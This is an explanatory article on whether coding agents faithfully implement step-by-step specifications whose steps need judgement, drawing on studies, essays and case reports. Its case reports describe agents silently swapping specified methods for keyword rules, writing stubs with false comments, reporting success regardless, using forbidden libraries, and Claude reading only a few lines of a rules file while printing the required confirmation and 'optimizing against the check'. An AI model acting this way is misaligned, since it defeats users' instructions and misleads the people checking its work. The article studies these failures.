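# Do coding agents follow step-by-step specifications that are hard to turn into code?

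## What a step-by-step specification asks of a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes code and runs commands in a loop until it considers a task done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. Often the user just names a bug or a feature, but sometimes the user provides a step-by-step specification, a written procedure that sets out how the program must work as well as what it must output. For example, a support team might write out how its staff sort complaints, or a scientist might paste in the method section of a paper, and the agent must then write a program that works the same way.

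A coding agent does not always follow every step of a specification. The program may run, and its output may look right, even though the agent has left out a step or replaced it with something easier. A departure is any difference between what the specification requires and what the code does. No published study seems to have directly measured how often agents depart from specifications at steps that have no ready-made form in code, so the evidence has to come from work on related questions.

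### How a coding agent works

*Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop, has access to tools and aims to complete a given goal. The model itself only turns text into more text. An ordinary program around it, which developers call the harness, does the rest.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop OpenAI built. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, some facts about the user's machine and the request itself. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times for a single request, until the model replies with a message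 to the user.

Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a minimal agent called Ark whose control loop is only 18 lines of code, and found the same type of loop in Codex and in the open-source agent OpenCode. In Ark, the model ends the work by choosing an action named "finish", and the harness then checks that the proposed change is well formed. Nothing in the loop compares the code with the request, so the loop relies on the model's judgment that the work is done.

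Besides the request, the prompt usually contains an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of each session. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes the contents of these files as "context, not enforced configuration". The model reads them but might not act on them. The same documentation advises users to write instructions concrete enough to verify, such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly". This advice suits indentation, but it is hard to see how anyone would apply it to a step like "decide whether these two customers have the same problem". Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends hooks for things that must happen every time. Hooks are scripts that the harness runs at fixed points, whatever the model decides.

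A specification can also disappear from the prompt during a task. The model retains nothing between queries, so the harness has to resend whatever the model needs, and the prompt has limited space. Ark resends the task and the instruction file every time, but only the four latest tool results. If the agent reads the specification from an ordinary file at the start, the text is gone from the prompt a few steps later unless the agent reads the file again. Codex keeps much more of the history, but replaces it with a shorter version once the conversation passes a certain length.

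Agents also use tests, which are small programs that run the code on a chosen input and pass or fail. According to Anthropic, Claude stops when the work looks done, but if it has a check it can run, it writes code, runs the check, reads the result and tries again until the check passes. Tests are therefore the clearest signal of success that an agent gets, though the agent sometimes writes them itself.

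A coding agent can pass every test it is able to run and still leave the job incomplete. Valente ran Ark, with the small model GPT-5.4 mini, once on each of ten maintenance tasks, and it failed two. In one, the agent renamed a function but missed some of the places that used the old name. In the other, it made the program reject invalid orders but overlooked a case in which the customer record had no identifier. Both times the agent's own tests passed, and only hidden checks revealed the gaps. Ten tasks are too few to estimate a failure rate.

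### Results and methods

A specification can state the result a program must produce, such as "Sort these names alphabetically", or the method it must follow, such as "Go through the list, swap any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeat until no swap is left". A program that sorts by a different method produces the same list, so a test that checks only the list can't show whether the program followed the specified method.

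The usual advice is to specify only results. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) had Claude Code write a small coding agent from a 926-word specification, and recommends sentences that name only inputs, outputs and conditions. The specification should describe what the program does, "not how". This makes sense as long as any method that gives the right result will do. Someone who writes a step-by-step specification goes against this advice on purpose. A scientist reproducing a finding, for example, needs the original paper's method, because another method would test something else. In other cases, the only way to define the right result is to describe how to reach it.

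To see what can go wrong, suppose a specification for sorting complaints about an app includes the step "put two complaints in the same group if one repair would resolve both." Three complaints come in.

- A: "App logs me out when I switch networks"
- B: "I must sign in again after leaving the house wifi"
- C: "App logs me out when I press the log-out button twice"

A person who knows a little about apps can see that A and B belong together because they describe the same fault. In each, the app loses the user's session when the connection changes, so one repair would fix both. C is separate because it is about a button, and it may not be a fault.

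The agent writes something else. Its program compares the words of two complaints, divides the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words in both together, and joins the two if the score is at least 0.4. (It ignores capitals and counts "log-out" as one word.)

| Pair | Shared words | All distinct words | Score | What the program does | What the specification requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
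| A and B | 1 | 17 | 0.06 | keeps them apart | join |
| A and C | 6 | 13 | 0.46 | joins them | keep apart |
| B and C | 2 | 19 | 0.11 | keeps them apart | keep apart |

A shares only the word "I" with B, but it shares "app logs me out when I" with C. The program therefore wrongly rates A as more similar to C than to B. Tuning the threshold does not help, because any threshold low enough to join A and B also joins A and C.

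Suppose the project's test checks that every complaint lands in exactly one group. The program passes, but so would a program that put every complaint in its own group. A person could write a better test by labelling some complaints by hand and requiring A and B to share a group, but they would have to judge in advance which complaints belong together, and the test would cover only the complaints they labelled.

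People who build tests for coding agents mostly try to avoid checking the method an agent uses. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are collections of tasks from real software projects in which hidden tests grade the agent's fix. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models look for tests in these collections that require more than the task description states. On their scale of 1 to 4, the worst score goes to tests that check how a programmer wrote the fix, for example by inspecting a private function that the description never mentions. The two models flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of the public ones in Pro. Most of these are milder cases, such as a test that requires one exact error message; 39 of 500 tasks in Verified and 115 of 731 in Pro got the worst score. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-bench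 Pro, also counts such tests among the reasons why about 30% of its tasks are broken, and says a test should define an "implementation-agnostic standard".

This is fair when the description leaves the method open, because a strict test would then reject correct work. But it also makes a high score on these benchmarks weak evidence about whether an agent follows a method when the user specifies one.

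The tests are incomplete even as a check on results. *SWE-Proof* (2026) took fixes that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified and used an automated auditor to write new tests that would distinguish each one from the original human fix. The auditor succeeded for 26.8% of these fixes.

Checking whether code follows a given method generally requires reading the code. *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes programs together with machine-checkable proofs of their correctness. The system includes a judge, a language-model agent that first looks for inputs on which the code fails. If the task asks for a particular algorithm, passing the tests is not enough, because the judge also turns down programs that use a different one. So the check is possible, at least for textbook algorithms that have a name and a known form. For procedures written in ordinary prose,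 it is less clear what the judge should compare the code with. *A Specification's Realm* (Marron and Harel, 2025) separates the faithfulness of an execution from the correctness of its outcome, and leaves open how to define or measure faithfulness when the instructions are in natural language.

### Where a step resists translation

The complaint step is difficult because it needs judgement. A judgement step is one that a competent person can carry out but for which nobody knows an exact rule. This puts it at odds with the classic idea of an algorithm. Marron and Harel quote the logician Stephen Kleene, who wrote in 1967 that following such a procedure requires "no insight or ingenuity or invention". The complaint step requires at least some insight into how apps fail. (Whether a specification that left nothing to insight would already be code is an old dispute.)

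A step with no exact rule can still be programmed, however, because the program can call a language model while it runs. For each pair of complaints, it sends the model both texts, asks whether one repair would settle both, and acts on the answer. The step then appears in the code as a prompt, in nearly the same words as in the specification. Such calls cost money and take time, and the model may give a different answer for the same pair tomorrow, so a user might have good reasons to forbid them. But if the user has not forbidden them, the lack of an exact rule does not by itself justify counting shared words instead.

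Other steps are exact but still hard, because they are unfamiliar or because the author has scattered them through pages of prose. Marron and Harel mention a paper on detecting vehicles in images whose algorithm consists of a list of changes to another published algorithm. Whoever implements it has to find the older algorithm, apply the changes in order and work out what each symbol refers to. Marron and Harel leave open whether piecing together a procedure from a multi-page paper counts as a basic skill or needs further explanation. Unfamiliar steps carry a particular risk with language models, which tend to write a default implementation for most common tasks unless told otherwise. When a procedure differs from the common one in a single detail, a model can easily write the common one instead.

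Finally, some steps can't be checked from the program's output. If a specification says "consider at least two possible causes for each complaint before settling on one", the output contains one cause per complaint whether or not the program considered another. The same can be true of efficiency requirements, because a slow algorithm and a fast one give the same answers on a small test. Asking for a log helps, but the agent also writes the code that produces the log, so the log may not reflect what the program did.

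These difficulties often come together. The complaint step needs judgement, and the finished groups do not show on what grounds the program formed them.

### Omissions, substitutions, stubs and weakened readings

Departures from a specification also differ in what the code does instead of the required step. The simplest departure is omission, where the code contains nothing for the step. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) tested a coding agent on tasks in Odoo, a business management system, using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. One rule required an employee's days off to be consecutive, but the agent ignored it and produced a schedule with scattered days off.

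In a substitution, the agent replaces the specified method with a different one. Ivanov and colleagues also had a policy of ordering only from American vendors. The database had a field for each vendor's country, but the agent's code tested whether the vendor's name contained words such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst". The agent made this substitution even though the step required no judgement and the correct code would have been about as short.

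A stub is code that stands in for a required part without doing its work. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, Adikari and Herath (2026) asked three inexpensive models (Gemini Flash 3, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) to write a Java method for each of 992 mathematical puzzles. The prompt told the models to keep their first attempt without checking it and not to hard-code known answers. Of 7,593 methods, 2,913 were stubs that did not compute the value they returned. In one batch, 792 methods produced an answer by scrambling the puzzle's number, and none of these answers was right. All 7,593 methods had exactly the prescribed name and form, so they would all have passed a check of form alone.

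The share of such methods ranged from 4.7% to 87.0%, depending on the combination of model, tool and prompt, and Adikari and Herath ran each combination only once. The setting makes stubs more likely because it bans revision and many of the puzzles are probably too hard for these models. The results are weak evidence of what the strongest models do when they have time to work.

The remaining kind, a weakened reading, is harder to identify. The code carries out the step, but in an easier sense than intended. An agent might take "one repair would settle both" to mean "both concern the same screen of the app" and carefully implement that. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term specification satisficing for cases in which the agent considers a choice that meets the requirement and then settles on one that does not, for a reason it finds acceptable.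 A weakened reading can be hard to distinguish from substitution. The word-counting program could be either, depending on whether the agent swapped the method outright or persuaded itself that "one repair" means similar wording. The code looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires reading the agent's reasoning.

Whether the agent reports the departure probably matters more to the user. If its closing message explains that the program groups complaints by shared words as a stopgap, the user can accept that or ask for something better. If the agent doesn't report it, the user has to discover it in the code or the results. Of the 2,913 methods in Adikari and Herath's study that did not compute their answer, 2,549 had no comment saying so, 18 had a comment falsely saying that the code had computed the value, and the rest had a comment saying the value was a placeholder. These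 counts cover only comments in the code, not what the agents told the user at the end.

Ivanov and colleagues found that their agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had followed the rules. They suspect that the feedback it gets causes this. A wrong field name in the code raises an error, which the agent can read and fix, but a purchase from the wrong country or a complaint in the wrong group raises no error.

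## Theory: can a specification be complete without being code?

When a program does not do what its user wanted, the fault may lie in the specification rather than the agent, because the agent has to decide whatever the specification leaves open. In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*, an essay on the blog Haskell for all, Gonzalez (2026) argues that any specification much looser than code will leave such gaps.

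### The argument that a precise specification is code

A program's behaviour depends on many small decisions, such as how long to wait before retrying after a failure. Gonzalez argues that a specification must settle these decisions if agents are to reliably produce a working program from it. That takes the precision of code, so the specification ends up as code or "something strongly resembling code". A less precise specification leaves gaps, which agents can't reliably fill because they "are not mind readers". Gonzalez cites the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who doubted that instructing machines in everyday language would make people's lives simpler and thought that mathematics had stagnated until it adopted formal symbols.

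The idea is also an old joke among programmers, and the essay expands on a comic-strip version of it. A software engineer of several decades, writing in Conffab's *Reports of code's death are greatly exaggerated* (2026), would largely have accepted the joke until about late 2025 but no longer agrees with it.

Gonzalez's main example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that manages a team of coding agents. OpenAI publishes a specification for Symphony and invites users to have their favourite agent build it from that document, in any programming language. Gonzalez points out that much of the document is effectively code. These parts leave an agent almost nothing to decide. They list database fields with their types, give the startup routine in pseudocode (an informal notation that reads like a program), and include a formula for the wait after a failure. The wait is 10 seconds before the first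 retry and doubles each time, up to a default limit of five minutes.

Gonzalez then asked Claude Code to build Symphony in the language Haskell. The result had several bugs, which Gonzalez had to prompt Claude to fix. Once the error messages stopped, Gonzalez tried a sample ticket asking for a blank git repository (an empty project folder with version tracking). The coding agent that Symphony started ran silently and made no progress. The specification was already a sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation.

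This is one attempt with one agent. Gonzalez does not name the model or trace the failures to particular lines of the specification, so it is unclear whether the specification left something out or Claude implemented something it did specify incorrectly. Gonzalez expects the objection that agents do better in more common languages, and replies that an agent which struggles with Haskell can't reliably generalise beyond its training data. That may be right, but if the failures are due to the agent's limitations, the trial is not much evidence that the specification was too loose.

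The essay's other example, the configuration file format YAML, has the same problem. Its specification is extremely detailed and has its own test suite, yet the vast majority of implementations do not fully conform to it. Implementers evidently depart from precise specifications too, so making a specification more detailed does not guarantee that they will follow it.

Whether a complete specification has to be code depends on what it must determine. If it must determine everything the program does, it probably needs the precision of code, but users rarely care about everything. For example, "The output contains exactly the names in the input, in alphabetical order" determines the result of a sorting program without being a program itself.

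Gonzalez's argument is stronger against step-by-step specifications, whose writers do care about the method. But even in these specifications, "sort the list with quicksort" describes a whole method in five words, because the reader already knows quicksort.

### Knowledge the author can leave out

Marron and Harel argue that the knowledge someone needs to carry out any one specification is finite and fits in a document of practical size, which they call the specification's realm. The realm explains the notation, identifies what each term refers to and how those things relate, and lists the causes and effects that matter. It also supplies instructions or tools for operations that the executor can't yet perform. In one of their examples, the specification is the rule for escaping a maze by keeping a hand on the wall, and the realm might explain to a software agent that "hand on wall" is a metaphor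 for a minimal numerical distance.

They also outline how to build a realm. The first step is to collect the specification's nouns, verbs and adjectives in a glossary, merge synonyms, and work out which actions trigger which events. The next step is to check whether the executor can perform each action, and to add a tool or a procedure made of smaller steps for any action it can't.

This answers part of Gonzalez's argument, because some of the precision a specification needs can be in the realm, as shared knowledge that many specifications reuse. A language model has already learned much of what would go into the realm, so the specification's author often doesn't have to write it down. This weakens a reply Gonzalez could make, that the realm is just the missing code in another document.

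Marron and Harel's position paper leaves detailed realms to future work, so nobody has tested its claim about practical size. They also admit that the questions can go on indefinitely, such as how many decimals the agent should compute for a number and how it should round. They suggest accepting defaults, choosing a more capable executor or revising the specification.

Judgement steps are harder to fit into a realm. For "one repair would resolve both", a realm could list common app faults, but the next complaint might involve one that isn't listed. Marron and Harel want the realm to make execution mechanical. They allow language models to help write the realm but not to take part in execution, so a judgement step seems to fall outside their scheme.

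Rubrics and examples can also make such a step clearer. OpenAI uses both to address a similar problem in its Model Spec, a public document in ordinary prose that describes how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the rubrics list considerations to weigh "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". The examples are short and usually pair a good answer with a bad one, often for a hard request near an important boundary. Whoever wrote the complaint procedure could add a few difficult pairs of complaints as examples. The step still would not be code, but the examples would narrow the range of reasonable readings, and the program could pass them on to a language model.

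The details an author can leave out also depend on who is reading. *All You Need is Specs?* (Breunig, 2026) discusses whenwords, a small software library that consists of a specification and no code. Suppose someone finds a bug in an agent's Elixir version and adds a line to the specification to prevent it. The new line may break the Ruby or Python versions, or versions by a different agent. Testing every change with four agents and 20 languages would mean testing 80 combinations. Breunig does not consider this a big problem for a library this small.

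### A 926-word specification, implemented twice

Monperrus's bootstrapping experiment looks like a counterexample to Gonzalez's claim. A language model wrote a 926-word specification of a coding agent, covering its user commands, its loop, and how it handles conversations, tools and errors. Monperrus gave the specification to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, and told it to implement the agent in a single Python file. The result worked without manual edits. Monperrus then gave this new agent the same specification and instruction, and it wrote a second working agent.

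Compiler writers have long considered the equivalent feat, a compiler that compiles itself, a milestone. Monperrus concludes that people should maintain and review the specification, because agents can regenerate the code from it at any time.

The experiment shows that a text an engineer can read in five minutes may be enough to get a working program, though this program was of a familiar kind. Several coding agents are open source, and the central loop can be very short (Valente's took 18 lines). Sonnet 4.6 had probably learned from many similar programs, so the specification only had to identify something the model could already write. A model also wrote the specification, so it likely described roughly what a model would build by default.

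The generated agent is a loop around a language model, so a model wrote the program in both rounds, and the second success mostly shows that the loop works. Monperrus checked both programs against the specification by hand, and reports neither a test suite nor a success rate over repeated attempts. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether agents follow a prescribed method, since Monperrus advises against specifying one.

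Monperrus acknowledges that earlier or smaller models fail at this task and leaves open whether the technique scales to specifications of 10,000 words or more. Monperrus takes Attractor, a specification of about 34,900 words published by the company StrongDM, as evidence that long specifications remain tractable, though harder to verify.

Monperrus suggests finding ambiguities by giving a specification to two engineers or two language models and comparing what the resulting programs do. This would catch many gaps, but it would miss any that both models fill with the same default, and models trained on similar code may share many defaults.

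### Filling a gap and contradicting the text

A relation described in a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson can help test whether an agent has filled a gap in the text or gone against it. A program meets a requirement only in combination with facts about the world it runs in. In symbols, this is K, S ⊢ R, meaning that the requirement R follows from the domain knowledge K and the machine's behaviour S. Zave and Jackson call S the specification, but "choice" avoids confusion with the user's document. A choice therefore meets a requirement only under certain premises, and one can ask whether those premises are true.

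Ivanov and colleagues tested an agent that had a policy of ordering only from American vendors. The agent turned this policy into a search for words such as "American" or "Northern" in vendors' names. Checking the country field would meet the policy if the database records countries correctly, which is a reasonable assumption. Searching names meets it only if every vendor with such a name is American, which is a guess the agent could have checked against the country field.

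An agent fills a gap when the specification allows several choices and the one it picks meets every stated requirement under premises nobody would dispute. Symphony's specification leaves the programming language to the user and the agent, so writing Symphony in Haskell does not contradict it. An agent contradicts the specification when its choice fails a requirement, or meets it only under a premise the agent has reason to think false. A version of Symphony that always waited ten seconds before a retry would contradict the formula, even if it worked well.

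Many cases lie in between, because the agent doesn't know whether its premise is true. For example, grouping complaints by shared words assumes that people describe the same fault in the same words. An agent might believe this before it reads any complaints, but it can't reasonably believe it after reading two that describe one fault in different words.

A premise about results does not help when the requirement concerns the method, as with sorting by swapping neighbours. Marron and Harel guard against such substitutions by keeping ready-made replacements for the specified steps out of the realm. For example, binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search, so their realm for it must not include a function that does the whole search in one call.

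Gonzalez's argument therefore explains errors caused by gaps in a specification much better than errors that contradict it. A specification can leave many things open and still be clear about the one the agent got wrong, as with the policy on American vendors.

### What to do with a step that has no exact code

When a step requires judgement, a coding agent follows the specification most closely by having the program call a language model. This also assumes that the model judges about as well as the person the specification's author had in mind, but the user can test that on a few dozen labelled examples. The call may send customers' messages to an outside company, and the agent shouldn't decide to do that on its own.

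An approximation makes sense if the user has ruled out such calls, or if a rough version is enough for now. It still departs from the specification, so the agent should state the rule the code applies and where it is likely to fail. "Groups complaints by shared words, so it will separate complaints that describe the same fault in different words" is much more informative than "implemented grouping". The same note should be in the code, because anyone who runs the program later won't see the agent's closing message.

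Asking the user is best when the user can answer and the answer would change a lot of later work. For example, it makes sense to ask whether the program may call a language model. Asking for the exact rule for deciding that two complaints have the same cause is unlikely to help, because an author who knew the rule would probably have written it down. Questions also interrupt the work, which is a problem if the user has left the agent to run alone.

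### What developers ask of their models

In its March 2026 guidance, OpenAI expects an agent to work out the details of underspecified instructions on its own while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. When instructions conflict, the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of the one with higher authority.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026 and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions do not address. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, sums this up as a need to grasp what people want "rather than follow instructions word for word". Taken alone, that summary might seem to let an agent swap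 a specified method for one it considers better.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the revised Spec that warns against two extremes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not fully anticipate, while a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The model may raise considerations the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has made.

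For ambiguous requests, according to Mowshowitz, the Spec also advises covering all the likely readings if possible and asking for clarification as needed. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty, another of the Spec's five values, includes being truthful about what the model does and what it is uncertain about. An agent that decides the user only wants sensible-looking groups, and replaces the grouping step without saying so, goes against all of this.

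These norms are less clear when the letter and spirit of a request conflict, for example when an exact implementation would take a week and the user needs something tomorrow. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models, takes a similar middle position. It asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, so giving only one may be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should also consider the goal behind a request. For example, a user who asks for help with code wants the code as a whole to work.

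By this standard, an agent would be too literal if it refused to implement a step because the step has no exact rule, and too liberal if it replaced the step with a different method, since a user who writes out a method is asking for that method.

OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. The reasons it gave in March include that training can't cover every situation in real use, and that a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

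## Case reports: judgement steps replaced by fixed rules

Developers and researchers have described cases in which an agent wrote simpler code than the task called for. In many of them, the task required judgement, such as deciding what kind of document a file is, and the agent wrote a list of keywords instead. Sometimes the user had specified how the program should work, so the simpler code departed from the specification. Often, though, the user had stated only a goal and the agent chose a crude method, which may be poor engineering but doesn't violate any instruction about how to do the task.

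### When the user leaves the method open

*AI's Preference for Simple Rules Over Intelligence*, a short summary of an essay, gives the example of sorting project documents into standards, drawings, specifications, contracts and general notes. The assistant's program has a list of six keywords, each tied to a document type. It goes through the list in order, and the first keyword that occurs anywhere in the title or description decides the type. If none occurs, the document counts as "general". A few invented titles show how this goes wrong:

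| Title | What the program returns | Correct type |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection report, level 2 | specification | general |
| Contract for site inspection | specification | contract |
| Terms agreed between owner and builder | general | contract |
| Floor plan, east wing | general | drawing |

The first keyword on the list is "spec", which also appears inside the word "inspection". The summary omits the essay's author, the model and the prompt, and gives no count to support its claim that assistants do this "consistently", so it is more of an illustration than evidence.

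Coding agents may do the same when they repair chatbots, according to aaliyan1230 in *Agentic Instincts*. A customer asks for a file in unexpected words, the chatbot fails, and the coding agent adds a rule that sends a file whenever a message contains "invoice", "contract" or "file". The rule would also send a file in response to "How do I change my profile picture?", because "profile" contains "file". The agent's new test still passes because its sample message contains the same keyword as the original request. The essay describes a general pattern, not a particular incident.

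*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) provides much better documentation. The researchers had Claude Code write programs that grade other AI agents, such as a trip planner and a hotel-search assistant. Deciding whether an itinerary is good takes judgement, so a grading program can call a language model to do it. One program instead searched the itinerary for 30 action verbs. The researchers report that it gave "the museum was closed" the same score as a detailed plan for a visit.

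For the hotel-search assistant, the program had to grade whether the hotels were in the right place. In one version, the agent wrote a function that recognises only one location, San Francisco's Financial District. When a customer asks for that district, an answer scores 1 if it mentions "financial district", 0.5 if it mentions only "San Francisco", and 0 otherwise. Zhou and colleagues point out that a hotel in "Downtown SF" gets 0. The answer "Sorry, no hotels in the Financial District" would score 1. As printed, the function also gives 0 to every answer about another city, although one of the study's sample requests is for Hilton hotels in Miami.

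In another version, the agent could use Context7, a service that supplies current documentation for software libraries. This time it wrote a prompt asking a language model to consider the city, district and distance, and to return a score with a reason. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the documentation. Libraries change after a model's training ends, so code that calls a language model often fails if the agent writes it from memory. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 65% of grading programs ran and gave meaningful results when the agent had Context7, compared with 20% when it did not.

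So the agent may have used keywords because it couldn't get anything better to work. But the comparison covers only one pair of programs, and the researchers don't count how often documentation changed the method, so the difference could be due to chance.

They counted keyword rules in the programs that Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, wrote for all 20 agents in their collection. The request for these programs did not mention any method.

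| How the model worked | Keyword rules only | Keyword rules and a language model | Language model only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, no tools | 2 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Code, with the agent's source code | 3 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Code, with source code and logs | 5 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Code, with both, writing a plan first | 5 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| EvalAgent | 0 | 4 | 13 | 3 |

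EvalAgent, the researchers' own system, gives Claude Code written guidance on evaluation, templates and current documentation. It used keyword rules in 4 of 20 programs, compared with 7 to 15 for the other set-ups. Half of the plan-first programs contain a call to a language model but still score other things by keywords, so not knowing how to make such a call can't fully explain the use of keyword rules. The count includes any scoring against a fixed word list, and some of those lists may have been reasonable.

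### When the specification describes the step

The plan-first programs come closer to showing whether agents follow specifications. Claude Code wrote a plan and was then told to implement it. Its 1,031-line plan for a career-advice assistant called for a subject-matter expert to give a rating from 1 to 5. The code replaced the expert with a function called "check_keyword_presence". A program can't supply a human expert, but it could have produced a form for one to fill in, or asked a language model for the rating and labelled it as the model's. Since the same model wrote the plan, an outside author's unclear wording can't easily explain the substitution.

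*Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, an account from February 2026 on a New York University website, describes a Python program for analysing code in a specialised language. The author mainly used Claude Opus 4.5, and occasionally GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Part of the job was to tell whether a word names a variable, a theorem or a definition. The agent used regular expressions, which match patterns of characters. When these were not enough, it added rules of thumb, such as treating any word of fewer than three characters as a variable.

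So far the agent had only chosen a poor method. The user then told it to remove all the regular expressions, but it left some in.

The same author wanted the agents to inspect pairs of inputs and outputs, some of them hundreds of lines long. Claude would inspect one or two carefully and then write a script to compare the rest, often with regular expressions. This is probably the clearest case of a fixed rule replacing judgement that a user had asked for, because Claude had just shown that it could read the pairs. Codex almost always wrote that it was running out of time, even with plenty of context left, and tried to avoid the inspection. The author now recommends giving agents only five pairs per conversation.

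Agents also simplify steps that need no judgement, such as the policy on American vendors in the study by Ivanov and colleagues. Missing documentation may have contributed, as in the hotel case. The researchers had given their agent only basic examples of five of the business system's data models, so it may not have known about the country field, though a query would have revealed it.

The number of rules also seems to matter. Ivanov and colleagues used 20 scenarios from easy to very hard, each with at least two linked decisions and two constraints. In one, the agent had to supply chairs to two customers within their budgets and deadlines while keeping a profit margin of at least 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80% on the ten easy scenarios, but many tasks became difficult once they involved at least five decisions and five constraints. In some complex purchasing tasks, the agent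 correctly looked up the margin and delivery time requirements but then dropped them.

The researchers sort the failures into types but don't count each type, and some failures are unrelated to simplification. For example, when the agent had to scrap water-damaged circuit boards, it assumed they were in a fridge, found nothing there and concluded that someone had already discarded them.

### When the user prescribes a way of working

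A prescribed method can be awkward to implement even when it requires no judgement. In October 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wanted a web page that runs SLOCCount, an old tool for counting lines of code. He told Claude Code to use WebPerl, a version of the Perl language that runs in a browser, and to load the tool's original Perl code from a particular repository. Claude rewrote the tool in JavaScript instead. The page seemed to work, so Willison put it online.

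The prescribed approach was feasible, since Willison later coached Claude through it in about an hour. But the prompt was mistaken about SLOCCount, which turned out to include several C programs that Claude had to convert separately for the browser. An agent that followed the prompt exactly would probably have got stuck, and should then have asked about the problem or reported it. It is unclear whether Claude reached this problem before switching to JavaScript.

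Andreas Påhlsson-Notini describes a similar case in the April 2026 essay *Less human AI agents, please*. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Påhlsson-Notini specified the programming language, libraries and interface, but the agent used another language and a forbidden library from the start. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Påhlsson-Notini writes that agents faced with an awkward task "drift towards the familiar".

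Most of these reports concern Claude, but users have made similar complaints about other models. In *Agent not follow hard constraint*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports that agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly failed to use the tools they were told to use.

*Claude's malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a user who set up a hook that periodically instructed Claude to reread a file of coding rules before doing anything else. Claude complied only in part, opening the file each time but using an option to limit how many lines it read. The seven short reads covered 30, 30, 15, 12, 5, 10 and 10 lines, and left out about four-fifths of the file or more.

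The habit apparently began when the hook fired twice in a row. Claude had just read the whole file, so a second full read would have been pointless, but this doesn't excuse not reading the full file on later occasions.

Some commenters disagree with the author that this is misalignment. One argues that Claude has to ration its attention, and that an unexplained command in capital letters looks safe to ignore. That may explain the behaviour, and in some cases justify it, but reading ten lines of a long file does not count as rereading it. The harm is harder to assess, because the post replaces the real coding rules with an invented one about a peanut allergy. Another commenter suggests that the short reads may have led to better code.

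### How the users found out

| Case | Did the user prescribe the method? | What the agent reported | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document types | No | Unknown | Someone read the code |
| Hotel locations | No | Possibly a comment in the code | Researchers read the code |
| Career-advice plan | Yes, through the plan | Unknown | Researchers compared the plan with the code |
| Regular expressions | Yes, by ordering their removal | That it had removed them all | The user found some left |
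| American vendors | No, only the policy | Probably success, as in almost all runs | Researchers checked the database and the code |
| SLOCCount in the browser | Yes | Unknown, as Willison did not review the results | Willison looked more closely after putting the page online |
| Forbidden library | Yes | No clear notice, by its own later account | The user objected |
| Rereading the rules | Yes | "I reread CLAUDE2.md" | The user questioned Claude after it broke a rule |

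The comment in the hotel code describes the function as a fallback to keyword matching, but either the agent or the researchers could have written the comment.

In the rereading case, the hook told Claude to print exactly "I reread CLAUDE2.md" after each read. The user meant this as a check, but Claude could print the sentence no matter how little of the file it had read. A log of the tool calls and their options would have shown the short reads.

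None of these users seems to have learned of the problem from a clear message by the agent, but this may be because people are less likely to write about a departure that the agent reports. Agents do sometimes report them. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* reports that when the agent identified the root cause of a bug, it often said that fixing that cause would be a lot of work and that it preferred the simplest fix.

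The agents' explanations afterwards are less useful, because a model writes them in reply to a complaint and they may not describe what led to the behaviour. Påhlsson-Notini's agent replied that its mistake was failing to announce the new approach clearly at handover, not changing the code. Claude told the LessWrong author that it had "optimized against the check".

### Why these cases give no rate

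A single reliable case is enough to show that agents sometimes replace judgement with a fixed rule. Estimating how often they do it also requires knowing how many such steps they implemented faithfully, and people rarely write about those. This makes the behaviour look more common than it is, but departures that nobody notices also go unreported, which makes it look rarer. It is unclear which effect is larger.

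Most of the cases also involve models from 2025 or early 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. The only evidence about newer models is an anecdote. The LessWrong author asked the more recent Claude Fable 5 to handle an unusual case in a program, and it wrote code that detects the case and raises an error.

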